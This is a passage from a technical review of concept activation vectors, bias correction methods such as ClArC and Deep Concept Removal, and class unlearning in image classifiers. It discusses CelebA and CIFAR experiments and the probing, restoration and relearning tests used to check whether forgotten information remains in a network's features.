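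*Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) argues that a classifier's weights are often the wrong choice of concept vector, because the direction that best separates two groups may not be the direction in which the concept changes the features. In the example used earlier to compare erasure methods, the features were (a + b, b), where a encodes glasses and b encodes brightness. Putting glasses on a face changes only the first feature, so the concept's direction is (1, 0). A classifier detects glasses best by subtracting the second feature from the first, which gives the direction (1, −1). An output equal to the second feature depends on brightness and not on glasses. Its sensitivity along (1, 0) is correctly zero, but along the classifier's direction, scaled to length one, it is −0.71.

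The error also occurs in trained networks. Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023), in *From Hope to Safety*, added artefacts, such as a timestamp, to images so they could measure exactly how each artefact changed the features. In a VGG-16, a standard image network, the difference of averages had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with the average change, while the classifier-based CAVs stayed below 0.6.

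The difference of averages also picks up attributes correlated with the one being measured. Suppose the Male label adds a vector m to the features and Wearing Lipstick adds a vector l. In CelebA, the lipstick label is about 80 percentage points more common among women than men, so the difference between the average features of men and women is m − 0.80l. By the same reasoning, the difference for lipstick is l − 0.78m. Even if m and l are perpendicular and equally long, these two CAVs have a cosine similarity of −0.97. An output that depends only on l would then appear to depend strongly on Male.

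Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, found such patterns in networks trained to detect blond hair in CelebA. The CAVs for High Cheekbones, Smiling and Mouth Slightly Open pointed in similar directions, while the CAVs for mustaches and makeup pointed in opposite directions. When they added the necktie CAV to the features of a network that generates faces, the new faces had neckties, but some also gained mustaches and eyeglasses.

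To fix this, they fit the CAVs of all the attributes together, with a penalty that pushes the CAVs towards right angles with each other. The CAVs became almost perpendicular and on average detected their attributes nearly as well as before, though some got worse, Young most of all. In the example with m and l, correcting both CAVs equally would recover the true directions, because those are perpendicular. But if a network stores two attributes in overlapping directions, the penalty would still make their CAVs perpendicular, and they would be wrong. The autoencoders described earlier are an extreme case, because they stored pairs of attributes in opposite directions.

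### Scores that change between layers

A researcher also has to choose a layer, and neighbouring layers can give contradictory results. Aslam and colleagues trained several networks to distinguish blond from other hair in CelebA. Only about 0.65% of the blond people wear neckties, so a network can learn to treat a necktie as evidence against blond hair. The table shows the necktie TCAV scores for the "not blond" output of one of these networks, DenseNet-121, averaged over 30 CAVs.

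| Layer | Support vector machine | Standard deviation | Difference of averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third from the end of the last block | 0.99 | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| Second from the end | 0.52 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Last in the block | 0.45 | 0.34 | 1.00 |
| Pooled features before the head | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

With support vector machines, testing only one of the last two layers in the block would suggest that neckties have no significant effect, but the effect looks almost universal in the layers just before and after those two.

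Several papers report the same problem and suggest different remedies. *GCAV* (2025) found that scores varied widely between GoogleNet's layers, including one layer where every concept tested seemed important for zebras, and proposes a single global CAV for all layers. *α-TCAV* (2026) traces much of the variance to the counting step, which turns each sensitivity into 0 or 1. Averaging over several CAVs takes more computation and, according to the paper, makes the scores underconfident. *ICON decomposition* (2026) adds that small changes to a concept's examples can shift its score substantially, and that the score includes the contribution of correlated concepts.

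Aslam and colleagues recommend the difference of averages, computed at the last feature layer and used as a stand-in for the four or so layers before it. This is fast and gives highly repeatable scores, but they can still be wrong. On CelebA, the standard deviation of DenseNet-121's scores averaged only 0.003, yet the scores from the last layer in the block differed from those computed on the pooled features by an average of 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. This average covers neckties and other concepts, such as mustaches and lipstick in a gender classifier. If each concept has only one true effect on the output, at least one of the two layers must have given the wrong sign for most of them. On ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, support vector machines often agreed better between layers, and Aslam and colleagues recommend them there.

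### Three ways to correct a classifier

Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, use CAVs to stop a network from relying on an artefact. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language.) Their framework, Class Artifact Compensation or ClArC, has two versions, and Dreyer and colleagues added a third. They work as follows if the unwanted attribute is Eyeglasses and the CAV is v:

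- P-ClArC changes the features when the network is in use. It shifts each face along v until its component in that direction equals the average for faces without glasses. It needs no training.
- A-ClArC shifts every face to the average for faces *with* glasses while the network is being fine-tuned. The component along v is then the same for everyone, so it can't help to predict the label, and the network has to learn to do without it.
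- RR-ClArC (the letters stand for "right reason") leaves the features alone and adds a penalty to the training loss, the square of the concept sensitivity. The network can lower the penalty only by making its output flatter along v.

P-ClArC resembles the projections used by INLP and LEACE, but it also shifts faces that had less of the component than average, which adds some of the concept to them.

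RR-ClArC freezes every layer up to the one where the researcher fitted the CAV, because the CAV would otherwise stop representing the concept as the features changed. The attribute therefore stays as decodable at that layer as before. The method can also target a single output. When Dreyer and colleagues made ImageNet classifiers ignore a timestamp when predicting one kind of fish, the classifiers could still recognise digital clocks and other objects that resemble a timestamp. In a classifier with 40 CelebA outputs, a developer could in principle make Smiling independent of the Male direction and let Mustache keep using it.

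### Blond hair and collars

Dreyer and colleagues tested all three methods on a natural bias in CelebA. Dark-haired men in suits are common in the dataset, and networks trained to detect blond hair learn to treat a collar as evidence against it. The experiment used about 33,500 images, a tenth of the dataset plus all the remaining images with the Wearing Necktie label. About 6% of the blond people in this sample had collars. The networks were a VGG-16, a ResNet-18 and an EfficientNet-B0, each pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on hair colour for 40 epochs.

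The researchers computed the collar CAV at the last convolutional layer, as the difference between the average activations for blond people with and without collars. They fine-tuned each network for 10 more epochs with each method. For comparison, they also fine-tuned each network without correction and with an older method, RRR, which penalises the output's sensitivity to pixels in the collar region.

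In the table, "size" is the average absolute sensitivity along the CAV, in the paper's units. The last column gives the share of a heatmap that falls on the collar. The heatmap estimates how much each pixel contributed to the answer.

| Network | Method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with collars | TCAV score | Size | Heatmap on collar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | None | 93.7% | 82.8% | 0.37 | 0.92 | 13.6% |
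| | RRR | 93.7% | 91.2% | 0.43 | 0.88 | 2.0% |
| | P-ClArC | 56.6% | 60.8% | 0.19 | 1.24 | 4.3% |
| | A-ClArC | 93.0% | 90.4% | 0.44 | 0.95 | 9.5% |
| | RR-ClArC | 93.6% | 92.6% | 0.54 | 0.09 | 2.3% |
| ResNet-18 | None | 96.8% | 58.3% | 0.21 | 1.92 | 19.2% |
| | RRR | 95.5% | 74.7% | 0.92 | 1.86 | 7.7% |
| | P-ClArC | 96.5% | 64.4% | 0.06 | 2.03 | 7.7% |
| | A-ClArC | 96.1% | 62.9% | 0.38 | 1.43 | 17.0% |
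| | RR-ClArC | 95.8% | 75.3% | 0.61 | 0.04 | 9.1% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | None | 96.6% | 58.3% | 0.25 | 1.47 | 26.1% |
| | RRR | 95.4% | 75.6% | 0.50 | 1.09 | 14.3% |
| | P-ClArC | 96.8% | 55.0% | 0.05 | 0.85 | 25.9% |
| | A-ClArC | 96.7% | 60.6% | 0.24 | 1.27 | 21.8% |
| | RR-ClArC | 92.0% | 77.6% | 0.43 | 0.00 | 21.3% |

RR-ClArC had the highest accuracy on people with collars in all three networks, 10 to 19 points higher than with no correction. But it led RRR by at most 2 points, and the standard errors are mostly around 3, so we can't tell which of the two is better. RR-ClArC clearly beat A-ClArC on the ResNet-18 and the EfficientNet, but not on the VGG-16.

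Some of the gain could have come from predicting "blond" more often for everyone. By CelebA's labels, only about 1% of people with neckties are blond, so a classifier that always predicted "not blond" would be right for about 99% of them. The uncorrected ResNet-18 was right for only 58% of the test images with collars, so this test set must contain a much larger share of blond people. A general shift towards "blond" would raise accuracy on such a set even if the network relied on collars as much as before. It would also lower clean accuracy, which barely changed for the VGG-16 but fell by 4.6 points for the EfficientNet, so the VGG-16 result is the most convincing.

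The collar CAV may represent gender as well as collars. In CelebA, neckties occur mostly on men and blond hair mostly on women, so the difference between blond people with and without collars is also largely a difference between men and women. The correction may therefore have reduced the networks' reliance on gender too, which would be desirable in a hair classifier but makes the experiment a poor guide to removing a single attribute.

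P-ClArC's failure on the VGG-16, where clean accuracy fell to 57%, probably has a similar cause. Erogullari and colleagues tested this with an artificial bias. They put a timestamp on 40% of the blond people in CelebA and 0.5% of the others, and often added a white box to images with a timestamp. P-ClArC with an ordinary CAV for the timestamp only slightly improved a VGG-16's accuracy on images with timestamps and greatly reduced it on clean images. The network did well on both when the CAV was fitted to be orthogonal to those of the other attributes. Some of the damage from projecting out a concept can therefore come from a badly chosen direction rather than from the removal itself.

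### After training against the score

RR-ClArC reduced the size of the sensitivity by at least 90% in every network, as expected, because its training loss penalises the same quantity along the same CAV. The TCAV score is also a weak check. RRR gave the EfficientNet a perfect score of 0.50 but reduced the average size of the sensitivity only from 1.47 to 1.09.

A network can have a small gradient and still depend on the attribute. Suppose glasses add σ(10g) to the Smiling output, where σ is the logistic function, a smooth step from 0 to 1. At g = 1 and g = −1, the slope is less than 0.0005, so the penalty is almost zero. But putting on glasses moves g from −1 to 1 and raises the output by almost 1. Of the three networks, the VGG-16 could most easily learn such a step, because it has several nonlinear layers after the one with the CAV. Its heatmaps and accuracy on people with collars suggest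 that it did not learn one.

Once the earlier layers of the ResNet-18 and the EfficientNet are frozen, little besides a final linear layer can still change. A nearly linear output that is flat for small movements along the CAV is also flat for large ones, but it can still use the attribute through other directions. This may have happened in the EfficientNet, where sensitivity fell to 0.00 but the share of the heatmap on the collar fell only from 26.1% to 21.3%, with standard errors above 2 points. This evidence is indirect, because the researchers used CAVs to help locate the collars, and because long hair can cover a collar and is a legitimate clue to hair colour.

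Pahde and colleagues used a better check, measuring sensitivity along a direction that the training had not used. They corrected networks that estimate a child's age from hand X-rays and had learned to rely on artificial brightening. They then brightened test images and measured the sensitivity along the actual change in each image's features. For an EfficientNet corrected with a difference-of-averages CAV, the TCAV score's distance from the neutral 0.5 fell only from 0.46 to 0.37. Dreyer and colleagues had earlier applied the same method to the same task but scored their EfficientNet along the CAV itself, where the distance fell from 0.40 to 0.03. The two papers trained their networks separately, so the comparison is not exact. A score based on signs can also stay high even if the effect shrinks, and accuracy on brightened images did rise in Pahde and colleagues' experiment, from 46% to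 61%. Still, a score computed along the penalised direction seems to overstate the success of the correction considerably.

Anders and colleagues warned in 2020 that adding a term to the loss does not in general guarantee that a network uses its input correctly. They based this on earlier work showing that someone can alter a network to make its explanations arbitrary without changing its predictions.

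### Training against concept vectors at several layers

The ClArC methods try to change what the output uses. Klochkov, Ton and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Concept Removal*, also try to remove the concept from the features. Their method uses adversarial training with linear classifiers as the adversaries. It fits these classifiers on concept data separate from the main training images, so the main images need no concept labels. If the concept is gender and the task is hair colour, for example, the concept data could be images of brown-haired men and women.

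Klochkov and colleagues penalise the squared length of the adversary's weight vector, which is the CAV before scaling, instead of rewarding the encoder for the adversary's mistakes. They fit the adversary by logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. If the features hold no linear information about the concept, the best weights are all zero. They call penalising the squared length purely heuristic. However, if the two groups in the concept dataset are the same size and the adversary has no offset, the best weights are zero exactly when the groups' average features are equal, which is the condition for linear erasure.

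The method applies this penalty at several layers because of results from an experiment with handwritten digits. The researchers drew stripes behind each training digit, at an angle that revealed which digit it was, and tested the networks on digits without stripes. With the penalty only on the last feature layer, two small networks reached about 98% accuracy, but a third, whose middle layers were much wider than its last, reached only 84%. Adding a penalty at its widest layer raised its accuracy to about 98%. The researchers suggest that a network mixes a concept with other features when a wide layer feeds into a narrow one, so the concept must be removed before that point. They recommend penalties on most of the layers that come just before such a contraction.

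For CelebA, the researchers trained a ResNet-50 to detect blond hair and penalized its reliance on gender at three layers. Worst-group accuracy was 83.9%, compared with 79.7% for ordinary training and 86.9% for Group DRO, which uses gender labels for all the training images. The gain of 4.2 points over ordinary training is only slightly larger than the standard deviation between runs of ordinary training, 3.7 points. Ordinary training did far better here than the 44% to 47% reported earlier, probably because the researchers chose each method's settings by accuracy on labelled groups. On photographs of birds, where the unwanted concept was the background, the method scored 68.2%, against 85.5% for ordinary training. The researchers suspect that low-level features such as backgrounds are harder to remove.

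They also removed all blond men from the training images and then tested the networks on blond men. A ResNet-18 recognised 81.1% of them with the method and 73.3% without it, but the standard deviations were 8.5 and 6.5 points. None of these hair experiments tested whether gender was still decodable.

The researchers did measure decodability in another face classifier, a ResNet-18 trained to distinguish 1,255 university professors from 1,357 primary school teachers. The photographs came from an image search, and CelebA supplied only the examples for the concepts Male, Young and Eyeglasses. By a rough automatic count, 16% of the professors were women and 33% of the teachers were men.

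After ordinary training, gender had the largest sensitivity of the three concepts, and a linear classifier could recover it from the features with high accuracy. After Deep Concept Removal, the sensitivity to gender was well below that of the other two concepts, and the linear classifier did no better than chance on gender at the last layer. It still recovered Young and Eyeglasses almost as well as before. The TCAV scores hardly changed, staying close to 0 or 1 for all three concepts, because they depend only on the sign of each sensitivity.

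This is better evidence of removal than any of the ClArC experiments provide, but it covers only linear classifiers, the kind the training worked against. A nonlinear probe might still have recovered gender, as one did from CLIP features after LEACE, but Klochkov and colleagues did not train one.

In the last experiment, they trained an encoder on CelebA images without any target attribute, penalising linear information about Male at the final layer, and then fitted linear classifiers for three attributes. For Attractive, accuracy was 70.9%, and the rates of "yes" for men and women with the same true label differed by at most 7.3 points. A competing method had 74.6% accuracy and a gap of 14.8 points. Accuracy was about 80% for Bags Under Eyes and Big Nose. However, roughly four in five CelebA images lack each of these labels, so a classifier that nearly always answers "no" would have about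 the same accuracy and a small gap.

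## Forgotten classes in other image classifiers: probing, restoring and relearning

The CelebA experiments rarely compare an edited network's features with those of a network that never learned the attribute. Researchers who study ordinary image classes, such as birds or gas pumps, have made this comparison for many unlearning methods and have also tried to restore the forgotten classes. These experiments test most directly whether unlearning changes a network's features or only its outputs.

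The results apply only partly to face attributes, because image classes exclude one another. Each picture in CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, belongs to a single class such as bird or ship, and the network picks the class with the highest score. A face can be male, smiling and wearing glasses at once, and each attribute has its own yes-or-no output. Researchers can also compare a network that has unlearned a class with one retrained without that class, but they have no proper equivalent for attributes.

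### Zero accuracy at the output, 75% for a probe

In *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) applied standard unlearning methods to image classifiers. They then froze the encoders and trained a new linear head on all classes, including the forgotten ones. They used a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and a ResNet-50 for Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes.

The table shows how many test images of the forgotten classes the new head recognised. Random Label trains the network on forgotten images with wrong labels. SalUn does the same but updates only the weights with the largest gradients. NegGrad+ combines gradient ascent on the forgotten images with ordinary training on the rest. In every row except the first, the network's own output was right on at most 5.5% of the forgotten images.

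| Network | CIFAR-10, 1 class forgotten | CIFAR-100, 1 class forgotten | Tiny ImageNet, 20 classes forgotten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 75.0% | 66.1% |
| Retrained without the forgotten classes | 77.4% | 85.2% | 30.4% |
| Random Label | 92.5% | 79.0% | 57.8% |
| SalUn | 92.6% | 77.8% | 56.5% |
| SCRUB | 74.8% | 72.4% | 56.9% |
| NegGrad+ | 67.1% | 67.2% | 54.7% |

After SCRUB, the ResNet-18 never gave the right answer for the forgotten CIFAR-10 class, but a linear probe on its features recognised 74.8% of the images in that class. The probe recognised 77.4% using features from a retrained network that had never seen the class. The difference is well within the variation between classes (a standard deviation of 8.0 points for SCRUB), so on CIFAR-10 there is no sign that SCRUB suppressed the class in the output while leaving more of it in the features than retraining did.

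Random Label and SalUn did leave about 15 points more. On Tiny ImageNet, all four methods exceeded the retrained network by at least 24 points, strong evidence that something from the original training survived.

On CIFAR-100, the retrained network scored higher than all four methods and the original network. This may be because the score counts only images of the forgotten class, so predicting that class too often can raise a probe's score. The test set has 100 images of the forgotten class and 9,900 others, so a probe that wrongly assigned 1% of the others to the forgotten class would make 99 false detections.

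### Turning one weight vector around

Gao and colleagues explain the gap between output and probe with neural collapse, a pattern that networks approach when they train until they make almost no errors on the training data. It has four parts:

- All images of a class have nearly the same features, namely the class average.
- The class averages lie as far apart as possible, at equal distances. With three classes they form an equilateral triangle.
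- Each class's weight vector in the head points from the overall average towards the class average.
- The head therefore picks the class whose average is nearest.

Suppose three classes, A, B and C, have averages at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), and the head's weight vectors are the same three points. To forget A, a developer reverses its weight vector to (−1, 0) and changes nothing else.

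| Image | A's score before | A's score after | B's score | C's score | Answer after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | B or C |
| B | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | B |
| C | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | C |

The network now never classifies an image of A as "A", and it still classifies every B and C correctly. Its features are unchanged. Gao and colleagues prove that gradient ascent leads to a similar solution if the original network has collapsed, the features stay fixed and the loss penalises large weights. The forgotten class's weight vector ends up pointing directly away from its class average, and the other weight vectors turn slightly towards that average.

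This would not hide a face attribute with a single yes-or-no output, because anyone could undo the reversal by reading "yes" as "no".

In the trained networks, each retained class's weight vector stayed closely aligned with that class's average after unlearning, while the forgotten class's weight vector moved away from its class average. Gao and colleagues then froze the encoder and repeated the unlearning, updating only the head. On CIFAR-10 with one forgotten class, all seven methods they tried reduced output accuracy on that class to 0.01% or less, and accuracy on the other classes was between 93.1% and 94.5%.

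The experiment proves that changing the head is enough to reduce accuracy to zero, but methods that update the whole network may also change the features, and the probes suggest that some do. NegGrad+ lowered the probe's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94.0% to 67.1%, below that of the retrained network. Misalignment between features and head explains the results of Random Label and SalUn well, but only partly explains those of NegGrad+ and SCRUB.

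### What a network knows about a class it never saw

A network that has learned to tell cats, dogs and horses apart has features for fur, legs and ears, which also help to recognise a deer. Cai, Kim and Joo (2026), in *Forgotten but Recognizable*, measured this effect across many datasets and networks. A linear probe recognised 75.5% of images from the forgotten classes in a ResNet-18 retrained on CIFAR-100 without those classes, compared with 4.6% in a network with random weights. The probe's accuracy on forgotten classes therefore comes from training on the other classes, and it was higher in settings where the original network was more accurate.

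A successful probe is therefore poor evidence that a network has kept something from its training on the forgotten class. Comparing the network with a retrained one can show that, but some developers need to know more. Cai and colleagues distinguish removing the influence of a class's data from deleting knowledge of the class, and give the example of a service that releases face features. If the service deletes one person's photographs and retrains, it satisfies the request to delete the data, but a recipient who has other photographs of that person may still be able to use the new features to train a classifier to recognise them.

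In *Do Vision Models Truly Forget?*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) studied vertical federated learning, in which several parties each hold part of every input and send features to another party that holds the labels. Someone other than the model's owner may therefore see the features. They used a retrained network as the baseline throughout. They trained linear probes to separate the forgotten class from the rest, then subtracted the retrained network's probe accuracy from the unlearned network's.

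On chest X-rays from a COVID-19 collection, the Boundary Unlearning method reduced output accuracy on the forgotten class to zero, but the probe scored 94.7%, about 15 points above the retrained network. Accuracy on the other classes was also lower, at 77.9% compared with 92.8% after retraining. In a separate set of runs, Yu and colleagues probed the ResNet-18 at three depths.

| Dataset | Network | After first block | After second block | Last features |
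|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | Retrained | 71.4% | 78.7% | 79.5% |
| | Boundary Unlearning | 76.7% | 89.9% | 95.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Retrained | 67.6% | 76.2% | 83.3% |
| | Boundary Unlearning | 67.1% | 80.7% | 88.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | Retrained | 68.7% | 78.7% | 74.3% |
| | Boundary Unlearning | 69.3% | 78.2% | 79.4% |

In all three datasets the difference is largest in the last features, and on CIFAR-100 it appears only there. This makes sense if early layers detect edges and textures that are useful for any class, and later layers organise them by class. An auditor who checks only one early layer could conclude that an unlearned network matches a retrained one even when their last features clearly differ.

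The size of the excess also depends on the probe. With a small neural network as the probe, Boundary Unlearning's excess on CIFAR-10 shrank from 4.8 points to 0.4, because the neural probe recovered more from the retrained network. The two networks held almost the same amount of usable information about the forgotten class, but a linear probe could recover more of it from the unlearned network. On the X-rays, an excess of about 12 points remained with the neural probe.

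Yu and colleagues also tested unlearning on random sets of images instead of a whole class. Linear probes could not separate the forgotten images from others in any network, including the retrained one. Such a probe can test for a class or an attribute, but it can't show whether a network has forgotten one person's photographs.

### The choice of weights hardly matters

SalUn's designers expected that updating only the weights most relevant to the forgotten class would improve forgetting. Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* by updating a random half of the weights instead of the half SalUn chooses, and then by updating all the weights. They kept the loss, learning rate and starting network the same, and repeated the experiment for ten classes with three random seeds.

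The three versions gave almost identical linear probe results for the forgotten class, differing by at most 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.6 on CIFAR-100. Habbati and colleagues attribute this to where the gradients are concentrated. On CIFAR-10, about 92% of the squared gradient for the forgotten class lies in the last two blocks and the head before SalUn selects anything, so every version changes mainly those layers. The gradient for the retained classes is just as concentrated, so the pattern has little to do with the class to be forgotten.

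They then froze the last block and the head and trained only the earlier layers. Output accuracy on the forgotten class still fell to between 0% and 4%, so forgetting does not depend on changing the late layers. The concentration of gradients therefore explains why the choice of weights made no difference, but not how a network forgets. The result also qualifies the argument from neural collapse, because the features and head can become misaligned when only the features change.

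The forgotten class remained easy to find no matter which parts of the network the updates changed. The table gives two measures for CIFAR-100. In the prototype test, an attacker averages the features of five images from the forgotten class and classifies new images by how close their features are to that average.

| Network | Linear probe | Prototype test |
|---|---|---|
| SalUn | 92.5% | 25.5% |
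| Only early layers updated | 92.2% | 59.0% |
| Retrained | 87.4% | 25.5% |
| Untrained | – | 22.4% |

After SalUn, the linear probe still finds the forgotten class in more than 90% of cases, because updates to the late layers moved the class average without making the class hard to separate. On the prototype test alone, SalUn would appear to match retraining perfectly, and both would appear nearly as uninformative as an untrained network.

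Absolute probe scores also depend on the experimental set-up. For a ResNet-18 retrained on CIFAR-10 without one class, Habbati and colleagues report a probe score of 91.8%, while Gao and colleagues report 77.4%. A score from one paper is therefore a poor baseline for an unlearned network in another.

### Making the features forget

Gao and colleagues propose a way to prevent forgetting that happens only in the head. At the start of each training round, they compute each class's average features, subtract the overall average, scale the results to length one and use them as the head's weight vectors. They then keep the head fixed while an ordinary unlearning method trains the encoder. Because the forgotten class's weight vector always points at the class's own average, the network can stop recognising the class only by changing the features of that class's images.

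UNSIR is the only method that clearly succeeds on CIFAR-10 with one forgotten class. It first damages the network with artificial noise, then repairs it on retained images.

| Method | Probe, ordinary head | Probe, class-average head | Output, class-average head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random Label | 92.5% | 85.7% | 80.7% |
| SalUn | 92.6% | 84.7% | 78.1% |
| NegGrad+ | 67.1% | 68.0% | 54.5% |
| SCRUB | 74.8% | 60.7% | 33.8% |
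| UNSIR | 85.3% | 31.2% | 12.9% |

With Random Label and SalUn, the network still recognises about four in five images of the class it was supposed to forget. Gao and colleagues write that the new versions consistently leave less in the features than retraining does. Their figures contradict this for Random Label and SalUn on CIFAR-10, where the retrained network scores 77.4%, and for four of the five methods with 20 classes removed from Tiny ImageNet. The remedy does make the failure visible in the output, since a network that still encodes the class now tends to predict it.

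In *Representation Unlearning*, Almudévar and Ortega (2026) leave the encoder unchanged and train a small map after it that keeps retained images' features in place and moves those of forgotten images towards the features of the whole dataset. On CIFAR-100, this reduced accuracy on five forgotten classes to 0.2% with almost no loss of accuracy on the others. They acknowledge that the features before the map still encode the forgotten data, so the method protects only against someone who can't access those features.

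They judged class forgetting by the outputs, but their loss gives a reason to probe the transformed features too. It penalises the squared distance between a forgotten image's transformed features and those of images drawn from the whole dataset. This penalty is smallest at the overall average. If every forgotten image moved to that point, a new head could easily recognise them, because in a collapsed network no retained class lies there. In practice the map only partly follows this loss, and only a probe could show where the images end up.

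Cai and colleagues avoid this problem by making the features of each forgotten image resemble those of a retained class. Their method, ERASE, assigns a randomly chosen retained class to every image that the network recognises as forgotten. It then shifts and reshapes the image features to match the average and spread predicted for that class. New linear classifiers rarely recognised the forgotten classes afterwards. A second version, which stores each class's average and spread before any deletion, also kept detectors of edited images near chance.

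With 99 retained classes, an edit can make the features of a forgotten image resemble those of many other classes. Male has only one alternative value, so a matching edit would have to give men and women the same distribution of features, which would unavoidably reduce accuracy on attributes such as Wearing Lipstick.

### Putting the original features back

Where a probe reads a network's features, a restoration experiment changes them and lets the rest of the network respond. *Suppression or Deletion* does this with a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites the features at one layer as a combination of many parts, with only a few active for any given image. Ideally each part stands for something recognisable, such as feathers. The experiments used ViT-B/16, an image transformer, and forgot birds in CIFAR-10 and gas pumps in Imagenette, a ten-class selection from ImageNet. They proceeded as follows:

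1. Train the autoencoder so that at most 16 parts (32 for Imagenette) are active at once.
2. Discard parts that are always or never active. Score the others by F1 as detectors of the class, and keep the best 20 (40 for Imagenette).
3. Run the same image through the original and the unlearned network and compare these parts.
4. Replace each part's value in the unlearned network, u, with u + α(o − u), where o is its value in the original network. Let the remaining layers compute the answer.

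Setting the chosen parts to zero in the original network lowered accuracy on the forgotten class by 83 to 99 points, depending on the layer and dataset, and changed accuracy on the other classes by at most about half a point.

For eight of the 12 methods, including Random Label, SalUn, SCRUB and UNSIR, restoration raised accuracy on the forgotten class above 80% on both datasets in at least one of the three layers tested. The paper concludes that most methods suppress information instead of deleting it. Of the other four methods, Bad Teacher stayed below 10% and SSD reached at most 48%. The remaining two alter only a network's last layers. One of them, EU-K, stayed at 0% throughout, and the paper presents it as an example of effective deletion.

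There are several reasons to doubt this reading. With α = 1, the formula would restore the original values, but the experiments used α = 10, which goes far beyond them. For example, if a part has the value 2 in the original network and 1.5 in the unlearned one, the edited value is 6.5.

The original values also come from a network that still recognises birds, and the chosen parts are active mainly for birds. Inserting these values gives the later layers a signal that the picture shows a bird. When the network then outputs "bird", this shows that its later layers can respond to such a signal, but not that its own features contained one.

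The retrained network started from an encoder pretrained on a large general collection of photographs and was then trained on CIFAR-10 without birds. Even so, restoration raised its accuracy on birds from 0% to between 95.7% and 99.6%. The paper attributes this to bird features left over from pretraining, which is plausible for the encoder. But if the head was new, as is usual, its "bird" output was never trained to respond to those features. The amplified signal may have raised accuracy just by lowering the other nine scores.

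The formula also makes the opposite error, counting the shallowest possible suppression as deletion. If a developer changes only the head, the two networks have the same features at every earlier layer, so o − u is zero and there is nothing to restore. Accuracy would stay at 0%, apart from small errors in the autoencoder. This may explain EU-K's result. In its standard form, EU-K freezes the early layers and retrains the last few from scratch, so the tested layers may not have changed.

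Restoring a saved bias in the small models also reused part of the original network, but a bias is a single number and can't indicate which inputs contain the attribute. A fairer restoration test would set α to 1 and include a control that inserts values from a different image. It would also report how often the restored network labels pictures of ships as "bird". *Suppression or Deletion* reports restored accuracy only for the forgotten class. It also cautions that sparse autoencoders can find apparent features even in untrained networks.

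### Relearning without the original data

A probe needs labelled examples of the forgotten class, and Dolgova and colleagues' new heads never recognised forgotten classes when they trained only on retained images. Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026), in *Source-Free Class Relearning*, found a way to bring a class back with no images at all. The attacker needs only the unlearned network and the identity of the missing class:

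1. Draw random vectors in the feature space and let the head classify them.
2. For each retained class, keep the vectors that the head assigns to it most confidently, with that class as their label.
3. Also keep the vectors it assigns least confidently, and relabel them as the forgotten class.
4. Train the head on both sets, with the encoder frozen.

As in Dolgova and colleagues' theorem, the effect of a training step depends on a dot product. A step on a relabelled vector s raises the forgotten class's score for a real image with features z in proportion to s · z. The method can therefore work even if the random vectors don't resemble real features, as long as their average points in roughly the same direction as the forgotten class's average features. Dehghani and colleagues prove an approximate version of this condition for a single step.

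The table gives average results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with each of the ten classes forgotten in turn.

| Network | Forgotten class, before → after relearning | Other classes, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.0% → 32.7% | 95.2% → 92.4% |
| NegGrad+ | 0.0% → 23.1% | 88.6% → 86.3% |
| SCRUB | 0.0% → 33.2% | 94.3% → 91.1% |
| SalUn | 8.4% → 80.9% | 94.2% → 89.6% |
| DELETE | 0.0% → 95.2% | 95.0% → 90.8% |
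| Bad Teacher | 1.1% → 96.2% | 92.4% → 88.2% |

As with Gao and colleagues' probe, SCRUB matches the retrained network and SalUn exceeds it. Both findings are more credible because two very different tests agree. Bad Teacher had seemed to delete the class in the restoration experiment but is the easiest to reverse here. The networks differ, so the results don't strictly contradict each other, but they add to the doubts about restoration.

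The retrained network recovers the forgotten class because relearning trains its head to give that class's label to any image it can't confidently assign to another class. Images of a class that a network wasn't trained on often fit this description, and images of tractors or teapots might too. A test on unfamiliar images from outside CIFAR-10 would show how much of the recovery comes from recognising the forgotten class and how much comes from labelling whatever doesn't fit the others.

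The advantage over retraining is also less general than the CIFAR-10 results suggest. On Tiny ImageNet, relearning recovered 39.4% on average in the retrained networks, and only two of the ten unlearning methods exceeded that. Dehghani and colleagues emphasise the worst class for each method, which suits a security audit but makes the methods look more vulnerable than their averages do.

This attack has no direct equivalent for a face attribute, because it relies on the forgotten class occupying a region that no remaining class covers. The other 39 outputs of a CelebA classifier give ordinary predictions for both men and women, so low confidence in those predictions would not single out either group.

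### A matching experiment on CelebA

A comparable test on faces could start with a network trained on all 40 attributes. Eyeglasses would be a good first attribute to remove, because annotators agree on it and it is less entangled with other attributes than Male, which would be the harder second case. The researcher would compare four edits of the same network: deleting the output, retraining only the head, suppressing the output while training every layer, and erasing the attribute from the features.

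The main reference would be a set of networks trained from scratch on the same photographs with only the other 39 labels. The set needs several networks because Habbati and colleagues found that recovery on CIFAR-10 varied by 3 to 4 points between random seeds. If the original network started from a pretrained encoder, the references should start from the same one, with a further set starting from random weights. Probing an untrained network would show how much a probe can get from the raw image alone.

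The measurements would have to meet conditions that few of the existing studies meet together:

- Linear and nonlinear probes at several depths, tested on people who were not in the probes' training data. Each probe must first succeed on the original network.
- Balanced accuracy or AUROC instead of plain accuracy. CelebA's test set has about 1,300 faces with glasses, enough to measure how many of them a probe finds to within a point or two.
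- A predictor of the removed attribute that uses only the remaining 39 outputs, to show what the network still reports indirectly.
- For Male, separate tests among people with the same Wearing Lipstick label.
- Restoration at the original strength, with values from another face as a control and with the rate of false answers on faces without the attribute.
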